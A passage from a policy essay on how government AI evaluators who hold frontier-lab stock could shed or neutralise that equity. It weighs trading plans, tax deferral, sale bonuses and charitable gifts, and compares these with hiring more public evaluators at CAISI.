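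For a listed lab, the main problem is inside information, which an evaluator may not trade on. Before she starts work, she could adopt a trading plan like those that Anthropic requires of most of its own staff. According to Mint, the SEC requires at least 30 days between adopting such a plan and the first sale, so a firm that recruited her two months early could have her sell all her unlocked shares before the tests began. For locked shares, the plan would at least show the firm when her stake would fall. She should stay off the work until her stake was small enough.

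Tax may still discourage her. Congress could give contractor staff the tax deferral that federal employees get when they have to sell. Waiting ten years for $200,000 in tax would cost the government about $65,000 at 4 percent interest. The change would not help Judith unless it also covered gains on options.

The larger risk is abuse. Hill estimated that about 600 Anthropic employees held more than $100 million in stock. Someone with a $100 million gain could take a one-month consulting job and postpone $20 million in tax. A cap on the gain and a minimum period of service, perhaps two years, would make this much less attractive.

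A contractor could also pay a bonus to people who sell. The bonus would not have to replace the profit they might later have made, which the contractor could not afford. The person who sold 10,000 Anthropic shares in April missed a gain of about $571,000 by November, far more than most evaluation contracts could pay one employee. But nobody knew in April how much the shares would rise, and a seller who gets a fair price can invest the money elsewhere. The bonus only has to compensate her for paying tax earlier and for giving up an investment she expects to do better than others. A bonus of 10 percent on an $800,000 stake would cost $80,000. Colleagues who had never owned lab stock might reasonably resent that, because they would do the same work without a bonus.

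Some staff will give up their shares for other reasons. Anthropic may match an employee's gift of vested shares to charity, and it recorded a $2 billion expense in the third quarter of 2026 to match employees' August gifts, according to Protos. For people hired under the newer terms, the match is one share for each share given, so the charity would receive twice as much. An employee who planned to become an evaluator could give away stock before leaving. Her finances would no longer depend on that stock, though she might still care about the charity.

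### Hiring more public employees

The other way to reduce the shortage is to train more people who never acquire equity. If the government hired 50 such evaluators in addition to the 100 in the example, the number available for a comparison would rise from 40 to 90. At $250,000 each, they would cost $12.5 million a year, which is more than CAISI's reported budget. They could get clearances and build knowledge from one test to the next, and the criminal statute on financial interests would apply to them.

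The new employees would need access to frontier models and several years of practice before they could replace former lab researchers. CAISI was not hiring for any of its teams at the end of September. The labs would also make offers to the best new employees.
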